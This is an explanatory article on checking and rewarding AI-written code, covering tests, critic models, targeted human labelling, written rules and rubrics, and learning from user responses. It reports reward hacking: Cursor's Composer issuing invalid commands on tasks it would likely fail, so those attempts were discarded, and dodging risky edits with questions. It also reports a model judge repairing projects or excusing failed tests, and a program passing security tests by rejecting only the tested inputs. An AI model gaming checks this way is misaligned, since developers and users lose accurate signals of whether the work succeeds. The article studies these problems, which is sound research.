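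A simple rule filters out most of the bad tests by keeping a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong program fails it. Using this rule, Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that a fuller search had found in the SWE-smith data. The rule requires a trusted reference fix and an example of the mistake, so it can repair a known gap but can't show that no others remain.

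### What passing leaves open

Tests don't measure readability or good design. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better engineering trade-offs than others. If the reward is only 0 or 1, all the solutions that pass get the same reward.

Security is a harder case because tests can cover it in principle but seldom cover enough. In one of Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Pro, the task was to add an option that rejects untrusted arguments. The program passed the tests by rejecting only the two arguments that appeared in them. Ordinary users would not notice the flaw, but an attacker would have good reason to try other untrusted arguments, which the program would accept.

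Tests are also poor at judging appearance. A web page can run without errors and still have overlapping text or an ugly layout. The Qwen team first gave model judges each page's code, screenshots and a list of criteria. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91), but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. This makes them adequate for ranking models but much less so for providing a reward, which depends on individual answers. Models trained against judges of this kind also learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a real browser did not have this problem, and using it to select training examples raised another model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

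Finally, a test can't clarify what the user meant. SWE-bench Verified largely avoids this problem because, as Epoch AI points out, its selection process favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution. Everyday requests are vaguer. The Qwen team analysed about 125,000 sessions in which senior engineers at its own company worked with a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction. Of these complaints, 56.6% were due to faulty execution and 21.1% to misunderstanding the request. A model classified the messages, so the exact shares are uncertain, but misunderstanding was clearly common even when the users were experts who knew how to describe what they wanted.

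The four tests for the file-opening function have this limitation too. They require the function to refuse every symbolic link that leads out of /safedir. If the user had set up such links to share files between projects, a program could pass all four tests and still break the user's system.

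## How can limited human effort be made to go further?

A person still has to answer some questions about a program, such as whether a symbolic link is intentional. The table compares four ways to get more out of limited human time.

| Use of human time | What people do | How far it reaches | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the labeller | Judge an answer with a model's critique beside it | One answer at a time, with fewer missed bugs | The critique invents faults or misses real ones |
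| Label only hard cases | Judge the pairs that a model probably got wrong | The whole dataset, through a reward model | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
| Write rules | State a principle or checklist once | Every case the rule describes | The rule meets a case its writer didn't foresee |
| Learn from users | Accept, edit or reject code as they work | The questions users really ask | Users accept code that is wrong |

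### Helping the labeller find the bug

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. A critique quotes lines from an answer and explains what is wrong with each. Training such a model with RLHF requires people to judge critiques, which is hard when nobody knows which bugs the code contains. So contractors put the bugs there themselves:

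1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this step, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems or invented faults.
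4. The overall ratings trained a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

The finished system also generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of reward score and a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic evaluations. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

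For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural errors, which were ChatGPT mistakes that a labeller had already caught. CriticGPT's lead was larger on inserted bugs, but those resemble the bugs it trained on. The natural errors are biased in favour of the human critics, since they exclude every bug that the original labeller missed.

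McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they fell short. The main reason was that people made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes did not know a particular library, and some of the inserted bugs were hard to find.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than those of people working alone. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false claims, which requires someone who can recognise them.

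A labeller needs to know a lot to judge the critique of the file-opening function. CriticGPT correctly identified both flaws and recommended a Python function, os.path.commonpath, that compares whole directory names. Used on the paths in ChatGPT's code, this would reject /safedir_old but still let symbolic links through, because the code never resolves them. CriticGPT also objected that opening the file in read mode might create vulnerabilities, which is a poor criticism of a function that only had to open a file.

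In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of them.

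The experiment is better evidence that CriticGPT can identify answers worth checking than that its critiques help reviewers find problems. CriticGPT had selected the answers behind the 24%, but nobody had selected those behind the 6%, so comparing the two figures is not a fair measure of how much critiques help. Suppose a second reviewer working alone would find a serious problem in 6% of all answers, and CriticGPT flags a quarter of the answers, including all of those. Then 24% of the flagged answers (6/25) would have a serious problem even if reading the critique made no difference.

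An early version of the critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on hard contest problems. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair, without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault in a wrong one.

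They did not train a coding model on labels from assisted contractors, because doing so both with and without critiques was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that critiques could introduce new, consistent biases. For example, three labellers who read the same critique may all make the same mistake.

### From critic to code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI later built for everyday software development. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only a short piece of code, this reviewer can search the whole project and run programs. When people evaluated comments on recent changes to open-source projects, fewer of the reviewer's comments were wrong or unimportant than of those GPT-5 wrote when it saw only the changed lines.

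A reviewer that reports every suspicion wastes developers' time, and they soon ignore it. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment flagging a possible bug takes 5 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 10, and a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 5 minutes to deal with later, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly right, because checking it takes just as long.

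For training, OpenAI uses separate checks that are allowed to raise more false alarms, since no developer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both training and human review. A model trained heavily to pass a checker may learn overly cautious or stylised habits, which would make the checker a poor guide for human reviewers.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Contractors spending 50 minutes on each would need about 83,000 hours to review one day's worth. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written the whole change.

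These rates do not measure accuracy, because an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, but give no figure. They consider over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

A laboratory can also save effort by having people skip most cases. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors caught more problems when they first reviewed the answers whose critiques had scored highest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, apply a similar idea to preference labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the results. The reward model then scores the same pairs, and each gets a margin:

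margin = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected

The system keeps GPT-4o's label when the margin is large and positive, because the label fits the pattern in its other labels. If the margin is strongly negative, the label contradicts that pattern and the system reverses it automatically. People judge the doubtful pairs, whose margins are just above the strongly negative ones. For example, GPT-4o might prefer the flawed file-opening function because it is shorter. If the reward model has learned from other pairs that stricter path checks are better, it might score the flawed version 1.0 and the safe one 1.4. The margin is then −0.4, so the pair may go to a person.

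The next reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, and the process repeats. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh the human ones. In one test on chat data, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%, but only to 75.8% when Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor removed doubtful machine labels.

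They tested the method on HH-RLHF, the chat preference dataset mentioned earlier, and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. When people labelled 6% of the chat pairs, the reward model matched human choices 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. When they labelled 7% of the summary pairs, it matched 88.0% of the time, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. They then used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained language models on the new labels with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred each model's answers to those of a model without preference training.

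| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels even beat the fully human ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy pairs. The chat accuracy is surprisingly high, because if 39% of HH-RLHF comparisons are noisy, as estimated earlier, and their labels are effectively random, no model could match more than about 80% of the labels. Either that estimate is too high or the test labels were cleaner than the original data.

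These experiments did not test code, where the savings would probably be smaller. Having one developer judge each of a million pairs would cost $13 million at $100 an hour, so judging 6% of them at the same speed would cost $780,000. But the 6% would be the hard pairs. If each took 26 minutes, as the slowest judgements in CodePrefBench did, they would cost $2.6 million, which is still 80% less than judging every pair.

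The method can't easily find a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers process-lookup programs that pass their command through a shell, the reward model learns the same preference, the margins are large and positive, and the method doesn't send those pairs to a person. Xu and colleagues do have people check fewer than one in 1,000 of the most confident labels, which is at most 50 checks for 50,000 pairs. If one confident label in 100 contained this mistake, 50 checks would have only a 39% chance of including an example, and the checker would still have to recognise it. About 300 random checks would raise the chance to 95% and take about 39 hours of developers' time.

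### Choosing which answers to compare

RLTHF starts with a fixed set of pairs, but a laboratory can also choose which pairs to create. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models answer each request, a reward model estimates each answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two answers for labelling.

The rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose for choosing which answers to compare favour pairs with a large difference in quality. Suppose the estimated scores of four answers are 3 ± 0.5, 1 ± 1.5, 0.8 ± 1.5 and −1 ± 0.5. One of the rules would compare the first and last, because the first could be better by as much as 5 points. A rule based on uncertainty would compare the second and third, because it is unclear which is better. The proposed rules did better overall than those based on uncertainty, and matched or beat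 other methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

This result shows that the hardest comparisons aren't always the most useful to label. It doesn't contradict RLTHF, which is designed to find wrong labels in existing data. The drawback of preferring large differences for code is that it would often pair a working program with a broken one, and rarely pair two working programs of which only one is secure. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the labeller and tested the trained models on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat, so their results don't show how serious this drawback is.

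In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger saving at Google DeepMind. Their system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. It matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. They predict that their system with a million labels would match standard RLHF with a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

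The requests included coding, but a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of human labellers and also judged the results. It made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the experiment did not test what happens when every labeller misses the same bug. Human labellers would also slow the process down. Even with 64 developers working in parallel, 20,000 labels would take 312 rounds, and each round would last until the slowest person finished. At 26 minutes a round, that is 135 hours.

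Choosing comparisons carefully has some theoretical support. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on how many labels a method needs, taking into account how hard the dataset is, and describes it as the first such guarantee for this problem.

### Writing a rule once

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Instead of labelling harmful answers, people wrote a short list of principles. The model criticised its own answers against these principles, rewrote them and was trained on the rewritten answers. Then, with a principle in its prompt, a model chose the better answer in each pair of new answers, and its choices were used to train a reward model. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The method was designed to reduce harmful chat answers, but principles can also be written about code.

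One person who understands a security risk can write a rule that corrects a model judge even in languages and tasks that nobody has labelled. For example, a rule could require that a program never pass text from outside to a shell, and instead start the program it needs directly, with the text as an argument. A judge that applied this rule to the two process-lookup programs would choose the safer one, although all three developers in CodePrefBench chose the other. The rule also applies to a JavaScript function that converts uploaded pictures, where an attacker could hide a command in a file name.

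Suppose a user wants a small tool that runs any command they type on their own computer. They type a command that searches some log files and sends the matches to a second program for sorting. Only a shell can interpret the symbol that connects the two programs. The rule still favours a tool that starts the first program directly, but that tool would treat the symbol as ordinary text and fail. The text does come from outside the program, but from the computer's owner, who is entitled to run commands on it.

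The judge would make this mistake on every similar request, but a developer could correct all of these cases by adding one exception for users who ask to run their own commands. With preference labels, the developer would first have to work out that the labels shared a mistake, then find and replace each affected label.

OpenAI's code reviewer already follows rules like this, which a team keeps in a file with its project. For training, developers often break the rules down into a rubric. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) lists rubrics as one way to score coding agents without running tests, which can be slow. The web-page rubrics in *The Verification Horizon* averaged 25.9 items per task, on aspects such as function, content and layout. The Qwen team found that well-designed rubrics also made human evaluators agree more, partly because people otherwise tended to favour pages that looked impressive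 but didn't work.

A rubric can give a dangerous program a high score if every item counts equally. The flawed file-opening function might pass nine items out of ten and score 90%, even though the item it fails is the purpose of the request. The Qwen team therefore had a model judge whole projects by giving both an overall score and a pass rate for the checklist. *The Verification Horizon* claims that the overall score correlated with test results much more strongly than the pass rate did. But its figures support this for only two of the five versions of the judge's instructions, and the strongest correlation (0.62) was for a checklist.

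Adding rules can also make a judge worse. The Qwen team compared sets of instructions for its judge on 104 projects, each with up to four versions written by different models. With the first set, the judge picked the version with the best test results 57.9% of the time. It sometimes repaired a project before grading it or excused failed tests, so the team added rules against this. By the fourth set, it picked the best version 67.4% of the time. A fifth set, with long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures, reduced this to 59.6%. With about 100 projects, some of the drop may be due to chance, but it suggests that developers can't keep improving a judge by adding a rule for every mistake.

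### Learning from the people who use the code

Users judge code for free as they work, and they know what it is for. Cursor's editor offers suggestions as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept one. The model behind this feature handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, though it doesn't show a suggestion every time. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor turns the responses into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is:

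0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to others. Because this kind of training needs responses to the current model's suggestions, Cursor released each update to users and collected new data within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures apply to the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement was that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Jain reports no measure of whether the accepted code was correct.

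Training on acceptances can even favour the worse program. Suppose users accept the flawed file-opening function 60% of the time because it is short, and the safe version 50% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.25, so training makes the flawed version more common. The flawed version works on ordinary files, so the user may keep it for years without finding the bug. Rejections can also be recorded wrongly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds, even though a careful programmer may still be reading it.

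Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on slower signals, such as whether an edit stays in the project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing an improved model as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is a better signal than whether the user accepts it at once, because the user has had time to run the code, though edits with unnoticed bugs can also stay.

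Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the feedback. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor then began counting these attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the reward again. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on benchmarks, because users are trying to get work done. Their argument is reasonable for failures that users notice.

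The users who respond are not a random sample, and their acceptance rate can rise even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose 900 users write Python and accept 80% of suggestions, while 100 write Bash and accept 40%. The overall rate is 76%. If half the Bash users give up and leave, the rate rises to 77.9%, and the training data now contains even less Bash. The model also gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. If it wrongly rates its Bash suggestions as useless and stops showing them, users have no way to correct that rating, even after the suggestions become good enough.

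Written replies contain more information than a key press. The engineers' sessions described earlier contained about 536,000 exchanges, and the Qwen team had a model label each reply as positive, neutral or negative. The model had to quote the words that supported its label and record separately whether any complaint was fair. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of the replies were positive and 76.6% were neutral, because satisfied users usually moved on to the next task.

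The team's best training method, which did not need pairs of answers, made the work that users had approved more likely than under the starting model, made the work they had criticised less likely, and used the rest as ordinary examples. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the sessions equally. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the criticised work instead lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because unsuccessful attempts still contain many useful steps.

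These results are more convincing evidence of better code than a higher acceptance rate, because the improvement was measured by tests rather than by users' approval. But the training formula changed along with the use of feedback. Training with the users' verdicts shuffled at random would show how much of the gain came from the verdicts.
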